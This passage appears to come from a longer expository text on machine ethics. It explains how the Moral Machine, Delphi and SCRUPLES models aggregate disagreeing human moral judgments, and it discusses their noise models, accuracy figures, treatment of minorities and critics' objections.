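Each visitor judges 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes. In some, an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In others, the car must kill either its passengers or some pedestrians. The groups combine 20 types of character, including a girl, an old man, a pregnant woman, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, crossing illegally, or crossing where there is no signal. Many dilemmas deliberately contrast groups, such as young and old, women and men, or humans and animals, and others mix the characters at random. The site also records how long each answer takes and roughly where the visitor is.

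Edmond Awad and others published the main analysis in 2018. The site had randomised the characters, so they could estimate the average effect of each attribute by comparing how often people spared characters with and without it. This method requires no assumption about how people's errors are distributed. The largest effects favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers also sorted countries into three clusters (Western, Eastern and Southern) and found, for example, that the preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern one. But each effect is an average over all circumstances, so the estimate for youth is the same whether a child was crossing legally or against a red light. Predicting the verdict on a particular dilemma requires a model of how the considerations combine.

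Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fit separate weights on the considerations for each person and assume these weights vary around a group norm. Noothigattu and colleagues also fit weights for each person, then average them into one model for the car to use. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fit a single set of weights to everyone's answers.

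Suppose 60% of people always save a young pedestrian over an old one, and 40% always do the opposite.

| Model | Hidden quantity | What happens to the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Personal weights around a group norm | Each person's weights, and the norm | Some people get positive weights for youth and others negative ones |
| One model per voter, then an average | Each voter's weights, then their mean | The personal weights differ, but the car uses only the mean |
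| One set of weights for everyone | The weights of a typical respondent | Everyone slightly favours the young, and 40% of answers are noise |

### Personal weights around a group norm

Kim and colleagues adapted Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum's model of how children learn morality. They replaced its weights on kin and group with weights on 18 features of the dilemma, so that a female doctor counts as both female and a doctor. A person's weights determine the value of each outcome, and a logistic function converts the difference in value into the probability of swerving.

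The model assumes that each individual's weights are drawn from a multivariate normal distribution centred on the group norm. The learner jointly infers the norm, the spread around it and every individual's weights, along with the correlations between weights. If people who care a lot about infants also tend to care a lot about pregnant women, a respondent's answers about infants help predict her answers about pregnant women, even if she has never judged a case involving one.

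The norm affects what one person's answers imply about her values. Suppose that in some country the average weight on saving a young person over an old one is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A respondent sees two dilemmas that differ only in age and saves the old person both times. Her answers alone are best fitted by an infinitely strong preference for the old. Combined with the norm, they count mainly as a sign of unusual values, and her most probable weight is exactly 0, which gives her a 50% chance of saving the young person next time. In a country where the standard deviation is only 0.3, the same answers count mainly as slips, and her most probable weight is 0.87, which gives her a 71% chance of saving the young person.

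To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors, trained on eight answers per person and predicted the other five. The full model's accuracy kept improving as they increased the number of people in the training data from 4 to 128. A version with personal weights but no shared norm didn't improve, because one visitor's answers couldn't help it predict another's. The researchers also report gains from describing characters by shared features instead of treating each character separately, and from letting weights differ between people. They treated all the sampled visitors as one group in this test, so the shared norm was that of the website's users, not of any particular country.

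Assuming a bell curve affects the estimates. In the 60–40 example, people fall into two separate groups, but the model treats them as one broad population centred between the groups, where nobody's weights lie. It pulls the estimates for respondents with few answers towards that centre. The model also doesn't separately measure how carefully people answer, so someone who clicks at random and someone who doesn't mind who dies will both get weights near zero.

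Response times might help to separate mistakes from different values. Kim and colleagues found, in 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, that people answered faster when the model's prediction of their verdict was more certain. They suggest that if someone hesitates for long and then gives an uncharacteristic answer, a learner should treat the answer as a likely mistake rather than a sign of different values. The finding fits the idea that close cases are harder, but scenes with many characters also take longer to read, which could account for part of the pattern.

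### One model per voter, then an average

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. They fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model, the Gaussian counterpart of the logistic model, to each person's comparisons. Each model had 23 weights, covering the 20 character types, the total number of characters, the legality of the crossing, and whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians. They then averaged the weights across all 1.3 million people.

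That leaves about 14 answers to determine 23 weights. With more weights than answers, some set of weights will often fit everything a person said, including any slips, leaving the model nothing to classify as noise. A simulation by Noothigattu and colleagues gives an idea of how much limited data can reduce accuracy. They created 20 voters with known weights on ten features, had each make 30 comparisons, and checked whether the fitted models chose the same winner as the true ones. The winners matched 84% of the time, and 92% of the time with 100 comparisons per voter. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, they matched 75% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few, and suggest Kim and colleagues' group norm as a remedy, since it uses everyone's answers to help estimate each person's weights.

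The best-known accuracy figures from this work compare the averaged model with a vote among the individual voter models. On 3,000 test cases, the two picked the same outcome 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. So averaging loses little compared with holding an election among the fitted models. The figures don't measure how well those models predict human verdicts, because errors in them would affect both sides of the comparison.

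The vote in that test used Borda count, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the car has the averaged model. In that model, the random errors have the same distribution for every outcome. So if outcome A has a higher value than outcome B, any ranking that puts A above B is at least as common among voters drawn from the model as the same ranking with A and B swapped. The highest-valued outcome is therefore among the winners under every rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never makes a winning outcome lose because a voter ranked it higher. Plurality, Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions. The car can skip the election and choose the outcome with the highest calculated value, which is useful when it has a fraction of a second to decide.

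This agreement holds for the imagined crowd, whose members share one set of values and differ only by random error. The rules can disagree for a real population with conflicting values, as in the earlier example where strict honesty beat each rival by a majority but lost the Borda count. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several averaged models might represent people more accurately, but their theorem would not apply to such a mixture.

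Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, because the size of the error is the same in everyone's model and so their weights are larger. Suppose one person chooses to swerve in a certain kind of case 98% of the time, and two others choose to stay on course 84% of the time. Their weights are about 2.05, −0.99 and −0.99, so the mean is slightly above zero and the car swerves, even though two of the three people usually choose to stay on course.

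### A neural network as a check on the data

Agrawal and colleagues used 15.2 million decisions about pedestrians to study which considerations a model needs. They began with simple softmax models and compared them with a neural network that could combine the features of a dilemma in any way. The table below shows the share of correct predictions. Every row except the last uses dilemmas held out from training.

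| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing | 63.0% |
| A value for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, plus contrasts between groups and their interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up what most people chose in that dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row gives an upper limit on accuracy for any method that ignores who is answering. This limit is somewhat too high, because the lookup uses the answers it is predicting and can't be wrong about a dilemma that only one person saw. The final model and the network may therefore be close to the best that one set of weights can do. At least a fifth of the answers are still wrongly predicted, and a model with one set of weights has to treat them all as noise. Because people saw thirteen varied dilemmas and weren't retested on the same ones, we can't tell how many of those answers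 came from people who waver and how many from people with settled but different values.

When a model fits badly, researchers usually look at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. Agrawal and colleagues show why this goes wrong in a large dataset. On average,

squared gap between model and data = squared gap between model and truth + variance of the noise,

where "truth" means the share of people who would choose each outcome if enough of them answered. With millions of distinct dilemmas, the very largest gaps are mostly noise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the largest gaps between the simple model and the neural network, which has smoothed out much of the noise by learning from similar dilemmas.

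The largest gap in the raw data illustrates the danger. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the records, 99.4% of 649 people chose to let the humans die. The simple model predicted 11.5%, and the network predicted 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 closely similar dilemmas, in which between 11.3% and 25.5% of people let the humans die.

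A learner who trusted the records for this dilemma, and assumed that each person was right 70% of the time, would get an evidence ratio of 236 digits in favour of saving the animals. Random slips can't explain the result, because if about 17% of people really would sacrifice the humans, chance would essentially never produce 645 such answers out of 649. Something must have distorted the data in one direction, but Agrawal and colleagues don't identify a cause. Swapped labels alone would not fully explain it, since correcting them would reduce the share choosing to sacrifice the humans to 0.6%, which is also far outside the range of the similar dilemmas. The 649 records may not be independent verdicts. Only the comparison with other dilemmas exposed the problem, and it would not have revealed a fault that affected all the dilemmas equally.

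Agrawal and colleagues revised the simple model by examining where its predictions differed from the network's. In one case, a person was crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. Most people chose to swerve and hit the animal. The simple model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers added a separate principle of saving humans over animals, then other contrasts such as young against old, and then combinations of these.

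They tested three of the resulting patterns in new experiments on about 2,000 paid online workers, having registered their predictions in advance:

- People saved criminals from being sacrificed for a dog less often than they saved other humans. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.
- People were more lenient towards children crossing illegally on their own than towards children crossing illegally with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences were significant.
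- When there was no signal and the car was heading for a man instead of a woman, or a large person instead of an athlete, people treated him or her almost like someone crossing illegally. They gave the woman and the athlete more benefit of the doubt. All four predicted differences were significant.

Replication shows that these patterns are lasting features of how such people judge, not accidents of one dataset, but it doesn't show that the judgments are sound. Excusing a child who doesn't understand traffic lights looks like a defensible principle. But Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the third pattern comes from motivated reasoning, in which people assume the worst about whoever they would rather not save. The model includes both patterns in the same way, as extra terms that improve its predictions.

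### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask what happens to a minority when a car uses averaged weights. In their simplified population there are two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. They draw each set of weights as an arrow of length one. The angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all dilemmas, and at 180 degrees about all of them. The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's, and the minority wins a share of the disputed cases equal to

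(angle between the average and the majority) ÷ (angle between the minority and the majority).

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and its share shrinks as it disagrees more with the majority. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's. This shortens the averaged arrow but barely turns it, and only the arrow's direction affects which outcome the car chooses.

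People can also misreport their values. If the majority can anticipate what the minority will report, it can exaggerate its own values in the opposite direction by just enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists if the angle is below about 155 degrees. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to answer strategically because the website controlled no cars, but people voting on how real cars behave might do so.

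Averaging honestly reported weights is still fairer to the minority than a majority vote on each dilemma, which the minority would always lose. Using the median of each weight instead of the mean makes it harder for an individual to gain by misreporting, but the majority would again win every dispute. Picking one person at random and using their weights would give the minority exactly its 30% share, and nobody would gain by lying. Feffer and colleagues note the standard objection that this leaves momentous decisions to chance, and they recommend that people also talk to each other before voting. A proportional share is also an odd goal on the independent-fact reading of moral judgment, because there is no merit in letting a group that is mistaken about who should live decide 30% of the cases.

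A minority might instead want protection from the outcomes it finds worst. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for deciding which options a society should permit, when each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. Under one rule, a 30% minority can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all of them prefer more than 70% of the options to it. A second rule also depends on how many people find the option acceptable. If the other 70% all do, the minority can block it when its members agree that more than 57% of the options are better. This rule also excludes any option that fewer than half of the people find acceptable.

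Dong and colleagues tested the rules on Moral Machine data from 137 voters, each represented by 24 weights learned from the dilemmas, with 100 possible policies per trial. In all 60 trials, at least one policy was acceptable to every voter, but the first blocking rule, used alone, also let through a policy that most voters rejected. A rule permitting whatever a majority accepts never let through a policy that a minority could have blocked under the first rule, but it did so in 37 of 60 trials on data from a kidney-allocation survey.

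This could mean that Moral Machine respondents have more in common than their split verdicts suggest, since people who disagree about which policy is best may still accept the same compromise. But the evidence for this is thin. Dong and colleagues didn't ask voters which policies they found acceptable. They generated the approvals from the weights, for example by assuming that each voter accepts her highest-ranked policies, up to a fixed share of the total. There were also only 137 voters, while millions of people used the site, so any pooling of respondents to create those voters would have removed some of the disagreement before the vote.

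### Who answered, and what they were asked

Anyone who found the Moral Machine could take part, and the respondents were disproportionately young, male and educated. Reweighting the answers to match a country's population can correct for these known differences, but not for whatever else distinguishes people who choose to judge hypothetical car crashes from people who don't. Kim and colleagues illustrate their model with a "group norm" for Denmark that they inferred from 99 visitors, and it represents Danes only to the extent that those visitors were typical of them.

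Noothigattu and colleagues are more concerned that users may have been poorly informed or hasty, and reply that much of this noise will cancel out in the average. As with any large majority, averaging cancels only independent errors, and it can't make up for a sample that leaves out people who would have disagreed. Their better answer comes from a different project, in which some of them helped the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue decide where to send donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, chosen because the decisions affected them. Many answered up to 100 questions, and a model fitted to each person's answers later predicted that person's choices about 90% of the time.

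The philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to using dilemmas like these as a benchmark for ethical machines. A benchmark needs right answers to score against, but philosophers invented trolley cases to isolate a consideration and draw out intuitions about it, often because the right answer is in dispute. On this view, a system's 77% match with Moral Machine verdicts measures how well it predicts Moral Machine users, not how ethical it is.

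Kim and colleagues can largely accept this objection, as can Agrawal and colleagues, because their accuracy figures are claims about psychology. The objection is stronger against Noothigattu and colleagues, who present their system as a way to automate ethical decisions. They propose following society's preferences only when every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law gives no answer, and they don't claim that the resulting verdicts are the moral truth. This is a political argument for deferring to the public, and they would need to explain why people's hypothetical answers on a website deserve that authority.

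Noothigattu and colleagues also admit that the list of features is contentious. It includes gender and profession, which many people think should play no part in deciding who lives. Every outcome on the site is a certain death, so the list leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm, and none of the models can recover how people would weigh a small chance of killing someone against a large chance of injuring several.

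## What do Delphi and similar systems do with disagreement?

Delphi is a language model that answers everyday moral questions with a single verdict, and most of the disagreement disappears before a user sees that verdict. The Moral Machine models could weigh only a fixed list of features, whereas Delphi accepts any act a user can describe in a sentence. It outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe it as a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States. They took an 11-billion-parameter model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. For most questions, Delphi outputs a class (good, discretionary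 or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

### What the 1.7 million judgments are

The figure counts training examples, and many examples can come from one person's verdict. The largest source is Social Chemistry, for which crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations. One rule is that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the developers reworded the rules as statements and questions, with and without the original situation. These rewordings account for about 1.45 million examples, or five per rule on average. Another source, Moral Stories, supplies up to twelve examples per story in the same way.

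| Source | Examples | Where the label comes from | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | about 1,449,000 | Crowd workers who wrote and categorised rules | Conflicting rules can stay in as separate examples |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | A crowd worker who wrote one moral and one immoral action to fit a rule | The label follows from the writing task, so nobody votes on it |
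| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Crowd workers who marked online posts as offensive or lewd | The developers converted the marks into "good" or "bad" |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Crowd workers who labelled short scenarios | The dataset's creators left out divisive cases |

(Another 28,000 examples compare two acts, but the developers didn't intend Delphi for comparisons.)

The Norm Bank takes its judgments from these datasets "as is", so the developers had no direct access to the people who made them. In the original papers that describe them, the annotators are mostly educated, white and American. These datasets therefore never included the disagreement that other populations would have expressed.

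ETHICS is the most open about removing disagreement. It uses scenarios selected to not be divisive and avoids topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The doctor's lie would probably have been excluded, much as it would have failed Rawls's requirement that competent judges agree.

In Social Chemistry, two workers who disagreed about a situation could write opposite rules, and both could enter the Norm Bank. But Delphi's developers also turned rules into claims for it to accept or reject. From the rule "it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend", they made one example that answers "yes" to that claim and another that answers "no" to "it's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend". They say these answers show whether *general society* agrees. So the examples present one worker's opinion twice as society's view, and the second marks the opposite opinion as false.

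The question also changes with the data from Social Bias Frames. The annotators said whether a post was offensive or lewd, and Delphi's developers took "offensive" to mean that posting it was bad. An annotator might find a joke offensive but still think it permissible to post, and she had no way to record that second judgment.

Some verdicts in the Norm Bank aren't moral judgments. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions because some moral psychologists deny that there is a coherent line between conventions and morality. That is a better reason for including manners than for including advice about allergies. One annotator could call drinking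 the soy milk "bad" because it is unwise, and another could call it "okay" because it harms nobody else. Both would be right, but a model with a single hidden fact would treat their answers as conflicting.

### The noise model Delphi implies

The Delphi paper doesn't describe a likelihood model of the annotators, but its method comes close to assuming one. Suppose 70% of annotators would call the doctor's lie wrong, and the dataset contains one annotator's verdict. There is a 30% chance that the stored label is "permissible". Training pushes the network towards the stored label, and nothing in the data indicates that another annotator might have disagreed.

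If the data contain many similar lies, the network could still learn that people label them "wrong" about 70% of the time. Talat and colleagues write that a good model of this kind could at best give the same spread of answers as a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken when they supplied it. But a user who asks Delphi about the lie gets one answer. If Delphi always gives the most probable answer, it will answer "it's wrong" every time, just as it would if everyone agreed.

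In effect, the method assumes that each description has a typical verdict and that annotators depart from it at random. It doesn't record who gave which verdict, so it can't estimate anyone's reliability or values. A dissenting verdict has the same effect on the prediction whether the annotator clicked carelessly or reasoned carefully.

### What does 92.8% measure?

Jiang and colleagues' best-known result is that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on examples held out from training. The introduction to the 2025 paper describes this figure as how often Delphi's predictions matched crowd workers' labels. The results and methods indicate instead that new crowd workers judged whether each of 1,000 Delphi answers was plausible, with three people assessing each answer and the majority deciding.

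On the second description, the score measures how often most raters could accept the system's answer. Someone who thinks the doctor's lie was permissible might still find "it's wrong" a plausible answer. Majority voting also hides dissent. If each rater independently accepted each answer with probability 0.84, at least two out of three would accept it about 93% of the time. The headline figure is therefore compatible with one rater in six rejecting any given answer.

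The developers also scored Delphi automatically against the stored labels. In the main version of this score, they merged "good" and "discretionary" into one class because the boundary between them is often unclear. As a result, a person who thinks an act is admirable and a person who thinks it is merely optional count as agreeing.

Many of the test cases seem easy. With only 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,400 examples, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy. The rest of the Norm Bank raised this to 93.2% in the same series of experiments. Contested cases could be concentrated among the remaining errors, but we can't tell from a single accuracy figure.

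The developers also compared Delphi with general-purpose language models. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with examples in its prompt, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. The GPT models date from 2020 to 2023, so these comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. Delphi also had an advantage because it had learned the Norm Bank's conventions, such as labelling unwise acts "bad", from more than a million examples.

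A smaller test gives better evidence that Delphi had learned more than which words sound bad. The developers wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple acts. Delphi labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. When context made people's verdicts better or worse, Delphi's output always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also matched the size of the change. This shows that Delphi can predict how a typical verdict depends on the details, but not whether it can identify a case on which people are split.

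### A dataset that keeps the votes

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) try to predict how people's moral judgments split in *SCRUPLES*. Their data come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply that the poster was wrong, someone else was, everybody was, or nobody was, or that they need more information. Social Chemistry took some of its situations from the same forum but had crowd workers write new rules about them. Lourie and colleagues instead kept the readers' votes, collecting 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes.

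In one anecdote, the writer told a salesman "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door, which a friend thought was rude. All seven readers who voted sided with the writer, but the friend's disagreement shows that a unanimous vote of seven may be weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. Half of the anecdotes have eight verdicts or fewer, while some have thousands.

Readers chose to take part and could see earlier comments before voting, so their votes are not fully independent, even though Lourie and colleagues tried to limit the influence of earlier comments. They counted only direct replies to the original post, and they recovered each post's original wording because posters sometimes edit their stories in response to comments.

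Lourie and colleagues also created 10,000 simpler dilemmas by pairing short descriptions of acts. In one, all five crowd workers thought telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The researchers vetted these workers with MACE, the annotator model that scores people by their agreement with others, so they may have screened out some sincere dissenters before measuring disagreement.

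### Unsure what people think, or sure that they are split?

Soft labels record the share of people who gave each verdict. Lourie and colleagues point out that when a system trained on them predicts that 50% of people will call an act wrong, the prediction can mean two things. It may reflect complete uncertainty about people's views, with everyone condemning the act and no one condemning it treated as equally likely, or it may reflect certainty that half of them will condemn it.

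They separate these cases by having the system predict a probability distribution over the possible shares. They use a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α for each possible verdict. The ratio of these numbers sets the expected shares, and their total sets how confident the prediction is. With α values of 7 and 3, the expected share saying "wrong" is 70%, but 60% or 80% is also plausible. With 700 and 300, almost all the probability is close to 70%.

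Suppose N people vote, and Yⱼ of them give verdict j. Let A be the sum of all the α values. The Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood, in its standard form, is

P(votes) = [N! Γ(A) / Γ(N + A)] × ∏ⱼ [Γ(Yⱼ + αⱼ) / (Yⱼ! Γ(αⱼ))].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (for positive whole numbers, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!). The formula averages the probability of the votes over every possible set of shares, weighting each set by how likely it is under the system's α values. Training adjusts these values to make the observed votes more probable.

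Two systems might predict what ten people will say about the doctor's lie. One has α values of (1, 1) for "wrong" and "permissible", and the other has (50, 50).

| | (1, 1) | (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share saying "wrong" | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the true share is between 40% and 60% | 20% | 96% |
| Probability of a five-to-five vote | 9% | 23% |
| Probability of seven "wrong" and three "permissible" | 9% | 12% |
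| Probability of ten "wrong" | 9% | 0.15% |
| Expected share saying "wrong" after a seven-to-three vote | 67% | 52% |

The first system represents ignorance about what people think, so it treats all eleven possible results as equally likely. The second represents confidence that people are divided. A five-to-five vote favours the second system, but if all ten people condemn the lie, the evidence favours the first by about 60 to 1. The last row shows how each system updates by adding the votes to its α values, so (1, 1) becomes (8, 4) and (50, 50) becomes (57, 53). The update changes the first system's forecast a lot and the second's hardly at all.

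The distinction requires several votes on the same act. When N is 1, the formula reduces to αⱼ/A, which is 0.5 for both systems whichever verdict the person gives. A system with this likelihood therefore can't learn how confident to be about the split from a dataset that stores one label per act, however many acts the dataset covers.

The (50, 50) prediction also can't distinguish people who waver from two firm camps, because the likelihood ignores who gave each verdict.

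In practice, keeping the votes helped more than the Dirichlet distribution did. Lourie and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, in four ways and compared its predicted vote shares with the real ones. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the verdicts people gave.

| Training target | Cross-entropy on anecdotes |
|---|---|
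| Majority verdict only | 1.043 |
| Soft labels | 1.027 |
| Every vote as a separate example | 1.045 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.027 |

Treating every vote as a separate example probably did badly because one anecdote with thousands of votes then outweighs hundreds of anecdotes with only a few votes each. Soft labels did as well as the Dirichlet method, and on the short dilemmas all three ways of using the full votes scored 0.570, against 0.578 for majority labels. However, this score measures only the predicted shares, not how well the Dirichlet method estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and those estimates are the main reason to use it.

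### How good could a prediction be?

Perfect accuracy is an unreasonable target when people disagree, because the majority of a few voters can differ from the majority of their community. Suppose an oracle knows what share of a community would give each verdict but not which members will vote. If 70% would call the lie wrong, the oracle predicts "wrong". But if only five people vote, there is a 16% chance that most of them will say "permissible", and the prediction will be scored as an error. At a 55 to 45 split, the chance is 41%.

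Lourie and colleagues estimate the oracle's score without knowing the true shares. They first fit one Dirichlet distribution to the votes on all the anecdotes to describe how divided the community usually is. They then update it with the votes on each anecdote to get a range of plausible shares for that anecdote. Finally, they calculate the oracle's score for each plausible set of shares and take the average. In simulations where they knew the true score, the estimate was within about 1% for accuracy and cross-entropy, even with three votes per item.

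On the anecdotes, Lourie and colleagues estimate that the oracle would have a cross-entropy of 0.742. The best trained model scored 1.030, and giving all five verdicts equal probability would score 1.609. The gap between 1.609 and 1.030 makes the model look better than it is, because a system that ignored the story and always predicted the overall frequency of each verdict should score roughly 1.13. (They report 1.609 for a baseline that ignores the stories, which is hard to reconcile with those frequencies.) If the 1.13 figure is about right, the model learned something from the stories, but much less than there was to learn.

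The best model came closer to the oracle on the short dilemmas, with a cross-entropy of 0.566 against the oracle's estimated 0.498. Lourie and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from following a complicated story rather than from making basic ethical judgments.

The oracle's score, like the 80.4% ceiling on the Moral Machine data, is a limit only for systems that don't know who is voting. If readers differ in lasting ways, a system that knew a reader's past verdicts might predict her next one better than the oracle could. The estimate therefore measures how much people disagree, but it doesn't show that their disagreement is irreducible noise.

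### Is a predicted verdict still a verdict?

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes what people judge and doesn't prescribe what anyone should do. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that produces moral judgments can't avoid being normative, whatever its developers intend. A moral judgment ranks some acts or states of the world as better than others, so issuing one means telling people how things ought to be. They add that describing the Norm Bank as a textbook for teaching machines already assumes that the machine will make moral decisions.

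*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argues that conflicting verdicts are expected in a description of people's ethics but can't simply be combined into one set of norms. A survey can report that some people condemn the doctor's lie and others excuse it, but a system that must give one verdict on the lie can't adopt both answers. The developers want diverse verdicts in the data and one consistent verdict as output, and on this view the first aim undermines the second.

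Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. They think people work out ethics through debate and dissent from accepted norms. An average captures opinion at one moment and leaves out the process by which a minority might change it. They consider systems like Delphi unsafe at any level of accuracy, because nobody can argue with such a system or hold it responsible for a bad answer.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an earlier paper by Delphi's developers, concedes part of this. Jiang and colleagues say that getting from descriptions of moral opinion to prescriptions would take further arguments, which they don't offer. They consider their method useful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they say, refining many people's judgments may lead towards them, as science developed from ordinary perception, and if there aren't, the result still describes the moral common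 sense that people share. The claim about common sense is much safer than the claim about moral truths, which requires people's verdicts to respond to those truths and their errors to cancel out. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that annotators share prejudices.

In their 2025 paper, they respond to the objection that people disagree too deeply for the project to work. They cite evidence from comparative law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have important similarities, and infer that a machine might be able to learn widely shared norms. That is a reasonable defence of using Delphi on theft or cruelty, but it doesn't answer the objection that Delphi issues its own verdict, and it helps little with cases where people disagree.

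A system like the one trained on Scruples could avoid having to resolve disagreement by reporting what share of people would call an act wrong, instead of calling it wrong itself. "It's wrong" contradicts someone who thinks a lie was kind, but she can accept "Seven in ten American crowd workers would call this lie wrong" because that is a claim about crowd workers.

But a prediction can be used normatively even if its wording isn't normative. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose among sentences that another language model had proposed for a story, keeping those it rated most morally positive. Human raters found the resulting stories more prosocial. Delphi's predictions of annotators' opinions determined which sentences were kept, and would have done so even if Delphi had expressed them as percentages.

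### Overruling the annotators

Jiang and colleagues accept that some shared opinions need correcting. They tested Delphi on 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, combined with 213 social groups, and counted any failure to affirm a right as an error. Delphi failed in 1.3% of cases, most often for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. It made no errors for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

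The error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2% when the researchers changed statements such as "poor people have the right to own property" to "poor people *should* have the right to own property". The first wording can be read as a claim about what happens in the world, in which case a "no" might accurately describe an injustice. Some of the original errors may therefore come from the ambiguity between describing and prescribing that Talat and colleagues criticize. To count any of the answers as errors, the researchers had to assume that everyone should have these rights. Few people will object to that assumption, but the researchers could not have obtained it by counting verdicts.

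They tried two corrections. For the first, called Delphi+, they selected 78,131 questions that the public had asked an online version of Delphi, many of them about race, gender or other identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Training on these answers lowered the error rate on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the test statements used "should". Crowd workers still supplied the answers, although the designers chose the questions.

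The second correction, Delphi-Hybrid, adds moral rules adapted from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It breaks a question into parts, rewords it, and collects Delphi's verdicts on all the versions and the rules' verdicts. For example, Delphi classifies "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, but it classifies "mass genocide" as negative, and several rules also give negative verdicts. An algorithm then searches for the highest-scoring set of verdicts to keep. A set gets 3 points for each verdict it keeps from Delphi on the original question or a rewording, 1 point for each other verdict it keeps, and 1 point for each contradiction it resolves by dropping at least one of the two verdicts. The final answer is the majority among the remaining verdicts.

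The weights determine how easily the rules can overrule Delphi. Suppose Delphi's verdict on the original question contradicts n one-point verdicts that agree with each other. Keeping everything earns 3 + n points. Dropping Delphi's verdict loses its 3 points but earns one point for each of the n contradictions it resolves, for a total of 2n. The algorithm therefore drops Delphi's verdict when more than three others contradict it. The researchers chose the weights by trying them on development data, and they say other sets of rules would work in the same framework.

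The hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7% on a set of morally charged questions that were difficult for Delphi, but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary Norm Bank examples. Neither change establishes that the hybrid's moral judgments got better or worse, because accuracy here measures agreement with annotators. A system that corrects a common prejudice will disagree with the annotators who hold it, which lowers its accuracy on the Norm Bank. On the difficult questions, the majority verdict of five annotators counted as correct, even when the five disagreed.

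## Is moral disagreement noise, plural values or error?

A system that overrides its annotators' verdicts with moral rules treats some of those verdicts as mistakes, while one that reports the share of people who gave each verdict treats none as mistakes. Which treatment is right depends on why people disagreed. They may have made random errors, they may hold different values, or some may be sincerely and consistently wrong.

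### One split, three models

In one pair of patients from the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, Patient A would gain more years of life from the transplant, while Patient B had waited longer and could work more hours afterwards. People chose A in 63% of answers and B in 37%. When the same person judged the pair twice, the two answers differed about 22% of the time.

If the split is pure noise, A is better and everyone sees this on 63% of occasions. On the other readings, people have settled leanings. Let s be the share of people who lean towards A, and let r be the probability that a person's answer matches her own leaning. Then

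share of answers for A = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r), and

chance that two answers from one person differ = 2r(1 − r).

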